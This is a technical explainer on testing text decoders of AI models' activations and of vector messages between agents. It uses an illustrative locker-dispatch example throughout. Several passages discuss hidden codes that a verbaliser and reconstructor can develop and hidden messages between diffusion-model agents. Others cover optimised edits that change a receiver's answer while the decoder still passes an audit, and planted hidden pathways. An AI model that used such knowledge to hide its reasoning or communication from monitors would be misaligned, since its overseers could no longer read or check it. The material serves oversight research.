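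As an extreme example, suppose the confound and the label always agree, and x is pure noise. The regression makes the average of x across the whole dataset the same for both labels. If x happens to average 0.2 higher for the first label in the training half, it must average 0.2 lower for that label in the test half. A classifier that learns the training pattern will therefore tend to get the test data wrong. In a simulation with perfect agreement and 1,000 features, accuracy fell to 0%.

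As with normalisation, estimating b from the training folds only fixes this. Accuracy on simulated noise then stayed at chance, and scores on real scans were lower than without correction but still above chance. Snoek and colleagues conclude that this is the only one of the methods that controls for confounds properly.

That conclusion may not carry over to language-model decoders. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) argue in *Confound-leakage* that removing confounds can itself cause leakage. A linear regression also removes only linear relationships. If fragile parcels made some number in the vectors vary twice as widely without changing its average, b would be zero, but a non-linear decoder could still detect fragility. The correction can also remove too much, because it subtracts any part of the locker signal that varies linearly with fragility.

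Testers should therefore check whether a correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* does this by testing, before and after each correction, whether the scans predict drinking, whether the scans predict each confound, and whether each confound predicts drinking. In the locker example, the decoder should no longer be able to predict fragility from the message after regression, and fragility should no longer predict the locker after matching.

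### Build pairs that differ in one fact

The company can edit a record and run the dispatcher again, so it doesn't have to correct its old data. None of the vendor's 400 messages is about a fragile parcel in locker 4, so matching can't produce an example, but the company can write such a record in seconds.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows how sensitive comparisons between matched prompts are. Merin made families of ten prompts that were identical except for one digit, so only that digit could cause a difference in the model's later states. A probe that used the contrast within each family identified the digit from the model's state at the end of the prompt, with an average accuracy of 79% or more in all four models. A standard probe, given one prompt at a time, scored at most 27% on the same families. Every token Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, including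 an irrelevant number and a colour word.

A decoder that seems to read a conclusion may therefore be reading the facts behind it. When the dispatcher chooses a locker using the parcel's size and a set of rules, the decoder could detect "large" and guess the usual locker for large parcels. Merin tests for this with twin problems that have the same kinds of numbers but a different operation, such as adding instead of subtracting. The company can likewise keep the parcel's size and change the rule. If the answer doesn't change with the rule, the decoder isn't reading the dispatcher's conclusion.

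Matched pairs control only for the factors they hold constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty is the same within each pair. A probe on the hidden states after 48 tokens picked the right answer in 74% of 73 pairs, while a baseline using question features and the model's token probabilities scored 52%. But a simple model that used the words in those 48 tokens scored 75%, so the wording of the answers could explain the probe's result even though the pairs ruled out difficulty.

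Tests can also include inputs whose cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes hidden states for the capabilities a query requires, and includes 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were right on 79% of them, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers. This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary queries, though a stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

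The locker company writes 200 pairs of new records. Within each pair only the locker differs, and across the pairs every locker is equally common among fragile parcels and other parcels. A fifth of the courier's questions still name the right locker, so the floor stays at 40%. The decoder's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%:

gain = (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 25%

The gain was 50% on the original messages, so half of it depended on fragility. A simple account fits both scores. Suppose the decoder reads the locker number from a quarter of the messages. For the rest, it copies the locker from the courier's question when the question names the right one, which happens a fifth of the time, and otherwise guesses from fragility. That guess is right 50% of the time on the original messages and 25% of the time on the matched ones:

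original: 0.25 + 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.50) = 0.70

matched: 0.25 + 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.55

The 70% figure is still a fair forecast of the decoder's accuracy as long as the company keeps its habits. It would no longer be reliable if a new manager moved the fragile parcels to lockers 3 and 4.

The company can make the test stricter by dropping the courier's question and counting only pairs where the decoder gets both lockers right. A decoder that relies on fragility alone gives the same answer to both messages, so it always scores zero.

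Drawing the locker at random for each record also protects against confounds that nobody listed, because a random draw is unrelated to the customer, the topic and everything else already in the record. It doesn't protect against cues that come with the locker. If every record for locker 4 includes an access code, the decoder can learn to detect the code, so the company has to put a code in all the records or in none.

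## Score each statement against close false alternatives

On the matched records, the vendor's decoder names the right locker 55% of the time. But each reading also makes other statements, such as that the parcel is fragile or that the customer is waiting, and the company wants to know which of these it can believe. Whole sentences are harder to mark right or wrong than locker numbers, and a false sentence can get a high mark on several of the scores developers use.

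### Scores that a false sentence can pass

Suppose a message means "The parcel is in locker 3, it is fragile, and the customer is waiting". The table compares two readings by the share of their words that also occur in that sentence, which is roughly what BLEU-1 measures.

| Reading | Shared words | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The parcel is in locker 2, it is fragile, and the customer is waiting" | 13 of 14 | No |
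| "Someone is here for a breakable package, look in the third locker" | 4 of 12 | Yes |

The false reading scores 93% and the true one 33%.

Similarity scores compare vector representations of two sentences. They handle synonyms better, but sentences that differ in one fact still get similar vectors. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another can also miss a small change. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a case in which an edit replaced "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling" in a description of a conversation. Such a model assigned a 97.6% probability that the edited version followed from the original, but it classified the same change correctly when given only the altered clause from each version.

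Another common test checks whether a reading is enough to pick the right item from a set of unrelated ones. Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like natural language autoencoders, found that its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the two models were working together, not that the descriptions were good. A vague description can pass this test, because "something about a parcel" is enough to find the right message if only one in 1,000 is about a parcel.

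### What a reconstruction score leaves out

Developers of natural language autoencoders rely mainly on the reconstruction score, which measures how closely the second model can rebuild a vector from the decoder's text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees that a person reading that text will learn anything true.

Two sentences are enough to see why. Suppose the vector h₂ comes from a message about locker 2 and h₃ from one about locker 3, and that the verbaliser describes both correctly. Now change both models. The verbaliser swaps the two sentences before printing them, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the vector. (The errors are illustrative.)

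| Vector | Original reading | Relabelled reading | Text after the reconstructor swaps it back | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | "Locker 2" | "Locker 3" | "Locker 2" | 0.10 |
| h₃ | "Locker 3" | "Locker 2" | "Locker 3" | 0.20 |

The average error is 0.15 before and after the change, so if the variance of the activations is 0.50, both pairs of models explain 70% of it. But anyone who believes the relabelled readings will open the wrong locker every time.

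The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling σ of the texts. If AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and ∘ means that the step on the left takes in the output of the step on the right, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

A reconstruction score only compares the original vector with the rebuilt one, so it is the same for every σ, even though what a reader comes to believe depends on which σ the two models happen to use.

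Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw the same distinction without the mathematics in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. They compare the mistake of trusting a description because it identifies the activation to treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

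The proof shows only what is possible. Training starts from English summaries, so a wholesale swap of meanings is unlikely. The paper acknowledges that reconstruction and accuracy might go together in the autoencoders people train, and there is some evidence that they do. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Claude models, the reconstruction score rose and the readings improved on five tasks with known answers. To find out how much reconstruction and accuracy can diverge in practice, researchers have looked for hidden codes in the readings and checked the readings' claims one by one.

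### Tests for hidden codes

If the verbaliser hides information in its choice of words or the order of its points, rewriting the text should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased readings, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the reading to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but both edits also removed content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes.

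These tests would probably miss the locker swap, though. A French translation of "locker 2" still names locker 2, and a reconstructor that handles French can map it to the vector for locker 3. The tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but not one in which false statements consistently stand for true ones.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of that second type in small artificial systems. The input texts came from templates with slots for facts, so Dingeto knew what each activation could contain. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on false wording to rebuild the vector. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser, the share of false statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the new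 reconstructor was not simply worse. The result may not carry over to large models that start from English summaries, but replacing the reconstructor is a useful check on any autoencoder.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Even without a code, most of the details in a reading can be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against that text. Claims about themes were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for other specific details, though the checking model made some mistakes. One reading of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of records that the passage didn't mention. During training, the reconstruction score rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

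Dingeto's audit of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B helps explain why training doesn't remove these errors. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its readings, changed each to a false alternative, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference, so a false claim usually brought the verbaliser no penalty. This figure is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive; in a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score also held up when Dingeto paraphrased the text and fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends on the text's general subject.

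Some of the missing details may not have been in the activation. Dingeto's probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If the activation didn't contain a detail, the verbaliser's error was to give a specific one when it should have given none.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses the most direct evidence, an experiment on the descriptions that an autoencoder learns from at the start of training. The researchers trained one pair of models for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. A second pair learned from statements Claude wrote that were related to each text but false. Both pairs then trained to reconstruct activations as usual, and a model judged whether their claims were plausible given the text.

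| Starting descriptions | Final variance explained | Plausible claims at the start of reconstruction training | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that started on false descriptions eventually reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary pair, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The ordinary pair's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved. The experiment used one small model and much less data than the original method, and nobody compared the judge's ratings with human ratings. The plausibility figures are also far below those for Opus 4.6, so they can't be used to estimate plausibility in larger systems. The comparison between the two pairs is more reliable because the same judge scored both.

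One likely reason false text can rebuild a vector so well is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an activation depends heavily on the words just before it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of a text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an autoencoder that took in activations from 12 positions.

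Bazzani and Mossing also tracked several abilities during training. All of them improved quickly in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the readings became less likely to reveal how a model had solved a maths problem or when a piece of prose was written. Stopping training at the best reconstruction score would therefore not produce the best tool for either task.

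### Read for themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes rather than believing every sentence, and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs across the readings of several tokens. To test the second rule, they decoded the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final reading also appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

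Independent evidence supports reading for themes. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out a writer's age group, native language or historical period. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given readings of its own activations than when given the text itself, so the readings must bring out information that the model can't easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this advantage may be smaller for stronger models.

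When a claim recurs across neighbouring activations, this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the activations resemble each other and the same verbaliser describes all of them. The company should check how often the claim also recurs in readings of messages from other examples, as it should for agreement between repeated samples.

The advice also leaves the company without the facts it most needs. The company would trust that a message concerns a parcel in a locker, which it already knows, but doubt the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that their results on false claims cover only statements about the input text, not statements about what the model was thinking.

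Training can reduce false details, but it can also hide the problem by making the readings vague. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for a further 50 steps with a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the readings became substantially more accurate. When they used such a judge throughout training, the readings made fewer false claims mainly because they became less specific. For example, one text announced an event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the autoencoder trained with a judge throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

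A vague reading contains few errors but also little information, so counting errors doesn't show whether a decoder is useful. A better test is whether the reading supports a specific true statement over an equally specific false one.

### Line up one true account with close rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* builds such a test from real conversations between people and chatbots:

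1. Cut a conversation off at one token and decode the model's activation there.
2. Have a language model write a short, true account of one aspect of the conversation, such as what the user asks for.
3. Have it edit this account into as many as eight fluent rivals, each with one or two claims changed. "The user asks about trademark compliance" might become "The user asks about copyright compliance".
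4. Keep a rival only if its new content is absent from the transcript and a judge with the transcript prefers the true account.
5. Give another judge the decoder's reading and the accounts in random order, and ask which account the reading supports.
6. Repeat step 5 with a reading from a different conversation to get the shuffled floor.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with the true account reworded, so that a judge can't succeed by matching phrases.

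In step 4, the judge has to choose the true account whichever comes first. This matters because the judge was strongly biased towards the first option. When it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half. With eight rivals, a judge that picks the true account scores 1. A judge that picks a rival scores 3.5/8, or about 0.44, because the true account loses to that rival and ties with the other seven. Guessing therefore averages 0.5. The floor is often higher than that, because rivals made by editing a true account can look like edits. Reporting the gain over the floor removes this advantage.

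An easier version replaces the rivals with true accounts of other conversations. This measures identification, whether the reading shows which conversation it came from. The harder version measures discrimination, whether it also shows which claims about that conversation are true. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations:

| What the judge receives | Wording of the true account | Identification score | Discrimination score | Floor for discrimination | Gain |
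|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Reworded | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |
| Reading | Original | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Reading | Reworded | 0.827 | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |

In identification, judges that used the readings or the activations gained 58% to 74%, except for one small entailment model, which failed. In discrimination, the judge with the readings gained only about 12%. On Gemma-3-12B it gained about 25%, still far below the 92% to 100% that a judge with the transcript gained.

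Another method is to convert the reading and each account into vectors with the autoencoder's own reconstructor, then choose the account closest to the reading. This gained 17.8% with the original wording but only 2.0%, indistinguishable from zero, when the true account was reworded, so the similarity score had mostly reflected familiar phrasing.

Hidden codes don't seem to explain the weak results. On Qwen's readings, a reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder did about as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage on Gemma's readings, but only with the original wording.

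The near-perfect scores with the transcript are partly a result of the test's design, because a false alternative was kept only if a judge with the transcript had rejected it. The test also decodes a single activation from the end of a conversation, which may not hold every detail. A linear probe trained on the activations gained 17% with the original wording and 5% with the reworded account, so the decoder may not be the only cause of the lost detail. The results also don't cover the larger autoencoders, and the one for Opus 4.6 might do better because more of its claims are true. But someone who has only the reading lacks the detail whether it was missing from the activation or lost in the decoding.

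Other decoders did no better. Judges gained at most 7% from the logit lens and 19% from an activation oracle. The oracle's only prompt was "Describe this text", which was not one of its training questions, so it might do better with questions about the specific accounts.

### Give each statement its own score

The locker company can use a simpler version with two options. It takes one statement at a time and asks a judge which of two versions the reading supports. If the reading supports neither, the judge guesses. These illustrative results come from the matched records, with half the parcels fragile and half the customers waiting:

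| True statement and its rival | True message | Other-example message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right locker, or one of the other three | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Fragile, or not fragile | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| The customer is waiting, or is not | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The 70% is consistent with the decoder's 55% accuracy. A third of the decoder's errors name the rival locker (15% of all messages). In the remaining 30% of messages, the reading names neither option, so the judge guesses and is right half the time, which adds 15 points to the 55. The gain is 25%, the same as when the company scored the locker number directly.

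The three statements' scores average 35%, which doesn't describe any of them accurately. The company can rely on the decoder for fragility, but should treat the locker number as weak evidence and ignore its statement about the customer.

### Did a hint cause the answer?

Someone could check all these statements against a transcript or a record, but auditors would most like to know things that no transcript shows, such as why a model gave a particular answer.

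*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests one such case. A model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, once without a hint and once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (D)". If it answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the change. In the control, the professor recommends B and the model keeps its original answer. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the letter it recommends, so only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases. The judge chooses whether the hint caused the answer or the model reached it on its own.

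In this test, hints that change an answer usually point to a wrong option, while the model's own answer is usually right. A judge with subject knowledge can therefore take a shortcut and attribute the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong. This rule alone scores 0.82 on the general-knowledge questions. The paper removes this advantage by also scoring sets in which every hint points to a wrong option.

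On these sets, no judge gained more than 8% from the readings or the activations. None of the 465 readings for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. But a linear probe for the hint's effect in Qwen's activations scored 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing, on general-knowledge questions that Qwen got wrong without help. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.67 to 0.96, and the token position was chosen from nine because such probes did best there. Even so, the result suggests that the activations held information about the hint that the readings left out.

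Bazzani and Mossing ran a different hint test on Qwen3-8B. The model saw 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Their judge had to tell from the reading at the last square whether that square had caused the model's mistake. The test used 438 cases where it had and 438 where it hadn't, matched for difficulty. The judge's score improved early in training, but neither longer training nor better inputs raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The probe result suggests otherwise, but it comes from other models and another type of hint, so it doesn't rule out their explanation.

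In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used marked options, but they asked whether the marks were beside correct answers, which is a fact about the text. A decoder could pass their test and still be unable to show whether the marks had influenced the model.

### Rare content and false alarms

A lineup always contains a true account, but in daily use most messages won't contain what an auditor is looking for. Suppose the company wants to find messages that tell the courier to leave a parcel without a signature, and that 1% of messages do. The decoder catches 90% of them and wrongly reports the instruction in 5% of the others. (These figures are illustrative.) Out of 10,000 messages:

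- 100 contain the instruction, and the decoder reports 90 of them.
- 9,900 don't, and the decoder reports 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 reports are true, or about 15%. If p is the share of messages with the content, s is the share of those that the decoder catches and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of reports that are true = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The next table keeps s at 90% and varies the other two.

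| Messages with the content | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for some tasks. Bazzani and Mossing measured about that rate when they used readings to detect whether a model knew it was making up a fact. But at that rate, if only one message in 1,000 contains the content, more than nine in ten reports of it will be false.

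Lineup scores can't be used to estimate f, because they measure how well a judge ranks accounts within one conversation, while a monitor has to apply one threshold to every message. The company should set the threshold on ordinary messages that it knows don't contain the instruction, then measure the false-alarm rate on a fresh set of such messages. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 fresh messages with no false alarms.

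A decoder can still save a lot of work when only 15% of its reports are true. The company would find 90 of the 100 instructions by checking 585 messages instead of 10,000. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the decoder's, about 77% of the messages that both flag will contain the instruction. Running the same decoder again wouldn't achieve this, because it would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

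## Change the message as the reading suggests and watch the receiver

The scores so far compare a reading with a record or transcript that shows what the message should contain. The courier's behaviour provides another check. If "locker 3" correctly describes message content that the courier uses, changing that content to "locker 2" should send the courier to locker 2. Changing one fact this way can show that the courier uses that fact, whereas swapping whole messages, as Zhang and Emu did, can show that it uses the message.

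### How to run the test

1. Write down the prediction. Using only the reading, the tester records which statement will change and what the receiver should then do.
2. Make the change, either by editing one fact in what the sender sees and generating the message again, or by editing the reading and turning the edit into a vector.
3. Run the receiver on the original and the changed message with the same prompt and settings.
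4. Repeat with a random change of the same size, and with an edit to a statement that has no bearing on the predicted action.
5. Count how often each kind of change leads to the predicted action.

Editing the reading requires a second model that turns text into vectors, such as the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder. If z is the original reading, z′ the edited one and m the message vector, the change is

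Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

m′ = m + α · ‖m‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the message. The tester should choose α on messages outside the test set, as with a decoder's layer. Adding only the difference keeps the parts of the message that the reading left out. For the random control, the tester replaces Δ / ‖Δ‖ with a random vector of length one.

The step that converts text to a vector is a weak point. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried an earlier version of this step with written descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's features. A language model given the descriptions usually identified fewer than half of the active features, and rebuilding a whole layer this way badly degraded the model under study. Reconstructors trained for the job do better, but not on all text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) trained one for Qwen3-1.7B that explained 63% of the variance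 on web and chat text but only 30% on the model's written reasoning. When an edit fails, the reading may still be correct and the reconstructor inaccurate.

### Change one fact at the sender

Changing the sender's input avoids this problem, because the sender then produces the new message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* reports tests of this kind on models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. In the simplest task, two agents each see part of a chain of lookup facts. There are 1,000 pairs of test cases. The two cases in a pair give the receiver the same context but differ in one of the sender's facts, which changes the right answer.

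When the researchers replaced the sender's fact, the receiver's answer changed in 89.4% of cases and matched the substituted target in 72.9%. In at least 16.5% of cases, the answer changed to something other than the target, so counting every change as a success would overstate the result. The receiver's accuracy with the true messages was also 72.9%, probably because each substituted message is the true message for the other half of the pair. A receiver that ignored the messages would give both halves the same answer and could be right at most half the time.

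In the second task, one agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and the other has the table of codes. When the researchers replaced an entry in the table without changing the first agent's context, the first agent gave the replacement code every time.

In the science-question test mentioned earlier, the researchers split the two supporting facts for each question between the agents and replaced whole messages. The receiver scored 80.8% with the right message, 72.6% with no message, and 46.8% with a message from a question that had a different answer. The wrong message did harm, but the test can't show which part of its content was responsible. Training encouraged the encoder to preserve the label of the right answer in its messages, so a wrong message may have delivered only a wrong label and no science. A decoder that turned such a message into a sentence about biology could be describing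 something the receiver never used.

The researchers point out that they didn't need to translate the vectors into sentences to show that the content mattered. For the same reason, their results validate the channel and not any decoder. To test a decoder, the company has to let the readings make the prediction. Suppose it changes a record from locker 3 to locker 2, and the courier and the decoder each process both messages:

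| Readings, before and after | Lockers the courier opens | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 2 | 3, then 2 | The decoder predicted the switch |
| 3, then 3 | 3, then 2 | The decoder missed a change that mattered |
| 3, then 2 | 3, then 3 | The decoder found a change that the courier ignored |
| 1, then 4 | 3, then 2 | The decoder detected a change but misread it |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, tested both the receiver and the decoder. Their agents, two copies of Qwen3-4B, passed key-value caches as messages. The researchers built pairs of messages that differed in one private fact. Changing that fact shifted the probability that the receiver gave the target answer by 13.8 percentage points. The decoder, a small model that picks from a list of possible answers, compared the facts in each message with the sender's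 public statement. It flagged 93.1% of the substituted messages and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine ones.

However, a decoder can detect a substitution without reading the message accurately. A simpler probe detected 97.9% of the substitutions but answered only 71.0% of questions about the facts correctly, compared with 99.5% for the main decoder. The 13.8 points are also an average, so the decoder may have flagged many substitutions that barely affected the receiver. A stricter test would check whether the receiver's answer changed in the same cases as the reading, and in the direction the reading predicted.

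### Edit the reading

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The reading at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in that reading, and added the resulting difference only at the line break.

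With a strong enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings in roughly equal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at about half. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word, because some were partly garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This suggests that the model's state at the line break influences the rhyme. But both words were in the edited text, so the vector may have made them more likely regardless of what the model had been planning.

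Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed a second experiment to rule out this explanation. It used the prompt described earlier, in which the user asks for an odd number and a line of code rewards even ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the difference over five readings and added it at one token, the bracket that closes the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit changed how the model treated even numbers without adding any number for it to repeat.

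Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice but doubt that the state has to be a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. That objection matters to an auditor who wants to know what a model believes, but less to the locker company, which only needs to know what makes the courier choose a locker.

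Another, simpler explanation is that any mention of a penalty might make the model follow the user's request more closely. Changing the reading to "odd is penalized" would test this. Odd numbers should become rarer if the model responds to the meaning of the edit, and more common if it only follows the request more closely.

Vitenko's experiment includes a control of this kind. The readings came from points between paragraphs in Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning about maths problems, and the last part of each reading predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced that part with one of two fixed texts. The "doubt" text predicted a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and the "continue" text predicted the next step of the solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt after one change at a single point.

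| Point of the change | No change | Random vector of the same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit moved the model in the direction its wording predicted, and much further than the random vector did. The opposite edit is the stricter control because it comes from the same reconstructor and has the same form. Vitenko kept the changes small because with larger ones even the control edits suppressed doubt.

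The wording of an edit matters too. Five paraphrases of the continue text gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. So a tester should choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

None of these experiments shows whether the original readings were right. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten texts about doubting and continuing would work as well if they were not based on a reading of the model's state. If they did, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can write effective vectors but would provide little evidence about the verbaliser. Likewise, adding "mouse" might change a rhyme even if the reading had been wrong about the rabbit.

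The company can check for this by starting some edits from a reading the decoder did not give. If the decoder reads a message as "locker 3", the company can compare the change from "locker 3" to "locker 2" with the change from "locker 4" to "locker 2". Both add locker 2, but only the first also removes locker 3, so the first should usually work better if the reading is right.

### Successes for the wrong reason

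An edited message may be unlike anything the sender would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common ways of altering a model's vectors often push them outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can set off computations that ordinary inputs never trigger. In that case, the receiver might do what the tester predicted for reasons unrelated to how it handles real messages.

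In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to altered vectors. The researchers then asked which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had relied on a planted pathway. Measuring how far a vector was from ordinary ones didn't help identify them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the vectors in successful interventions that relied on a pathway tended to be closer to ordinary ones than the vectors in other successful interventions.

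Optimising an intervention made this problem much worse. When the researchers searched for the direction that best produced the expected answer on this task, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on a planted pathway. The exceptions were pathways designed to be especially hard to detect, which the search used less often.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions showed signs of the problem. That is reassuring, but the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also found suspicious successes in one unmodified model when they excluded the most obvious directions from the search.

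The locker company should not keep adjusting an edit until the courier obeys. Optimisation can also fool the decoder. Wang and colleagues found that small, optimised changes to a message could alter the receiver's answer while the decoder's output still passed the audit.

To rule out an edit that works only by making a word more likely, the tester can predict an action that the edit doesn't name. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The company could list the colour of each locker's door in the courier's prompt and ask for the colour instead of the number. If locker 2 has a blue door, an edit that only makes "2" more likely won't produce "blue".

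### A true reading can fail the test

If all 16 vectors contain the locker number and the company edits only one, the courier can still get the number from the other 15. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the rhyme experiment may have been limited in a similar way, because the plan may have been spread over several tokens. They also suggest that the reconstruction may have been imperfect or the layer wrong. When they replaced the vector at the line break outright with one rebuilt from the edited reading, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. In the same test, Haiku 3.5 consistently switched to "mouse". Its autoencoder was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

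An edit may also have little effect because the model's state already contains the content it adds. Vitenko averaged the doubt edit over 35 points that each came just before a paragraph of doubt, then added the result throughout the model's reasoning. The number of doubting paragraphs did not clearly change, although single edits made before ordinary paragraphs had worked. The 35 states may already have contained most of what the edit was meant to add. Later layers can also compensate for a change in an earlier layer, which would hide its effect.

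A change at the sender helps separate these cases, because it should alter every copy of the fact. If the courier switches when the record changes but not when the company edits the reading, the courier uses the fact but the edit didn't get through. If the courier switches in neither case, it probably doesn't use the fact, even if the decoder read it correctly. Dingeto likewise distinguishes between how well a reconstructor picks up a change to a claim and how strongly the model responds to that change, and finds that the two can differ.

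To find out how widely a fact is spread across the message, the company can copy vectors from the changed message into the original one, a few at a time. If the courier switches lockers only after most of the vectors have changed, the message probably contains several copies of the locker number. *LatBridge* (2026), which studies how to replace models in systems that communicate in vectors, describes a similar procedure. It replaces between 10% and 100% of a message's vectors with vectors from other examples of the same task type and length, rescaled to the size of the old ones.

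### The courier switches lockers

The vendor trains a reconstructor that turns a reading into 16 vectors, and the company edits the readings of 100 messages from its matched records. Each edit names a locker that the courier didn't open when it got the original message. A trial counts as a success only if the courier then opens the locker named in the edit. For the two controls, the company keeps the same target locker and checks how often the courier opens it anyway. (The figures are illustrative.)

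| Change to the message | Courier opens the target locker |
|---|---|
| The reading names the target locker | 60 of 100 |
| The reading changes only whether the parcel is fragile | 6 of 100 |
| Random change of the same size | 5 of 100 |

The locker edits and the random changes differ by 55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 66 if the trials are independent. Neither disruption alone nor the mere fact that the change came from an edited sentence can explain this difference. The courier evidently acts on the locker content that the edits add.

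The company then separates the messages by whether the decoder's original reading was right. The decoder had named the right locker in 55 messages, and the courier switched in 33 of those (60%). The decoder had misread the other 45, and the courier switched in 27 of those (also 60%). The edits therefore worked equally well whether or not the decoder had read the message correctly. They are good evidence that the courier uses locker numbers, but the best estimate of how often the decoder reads those numbers correctly is still 55%.

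## Find what the decoder misses and where it stops working

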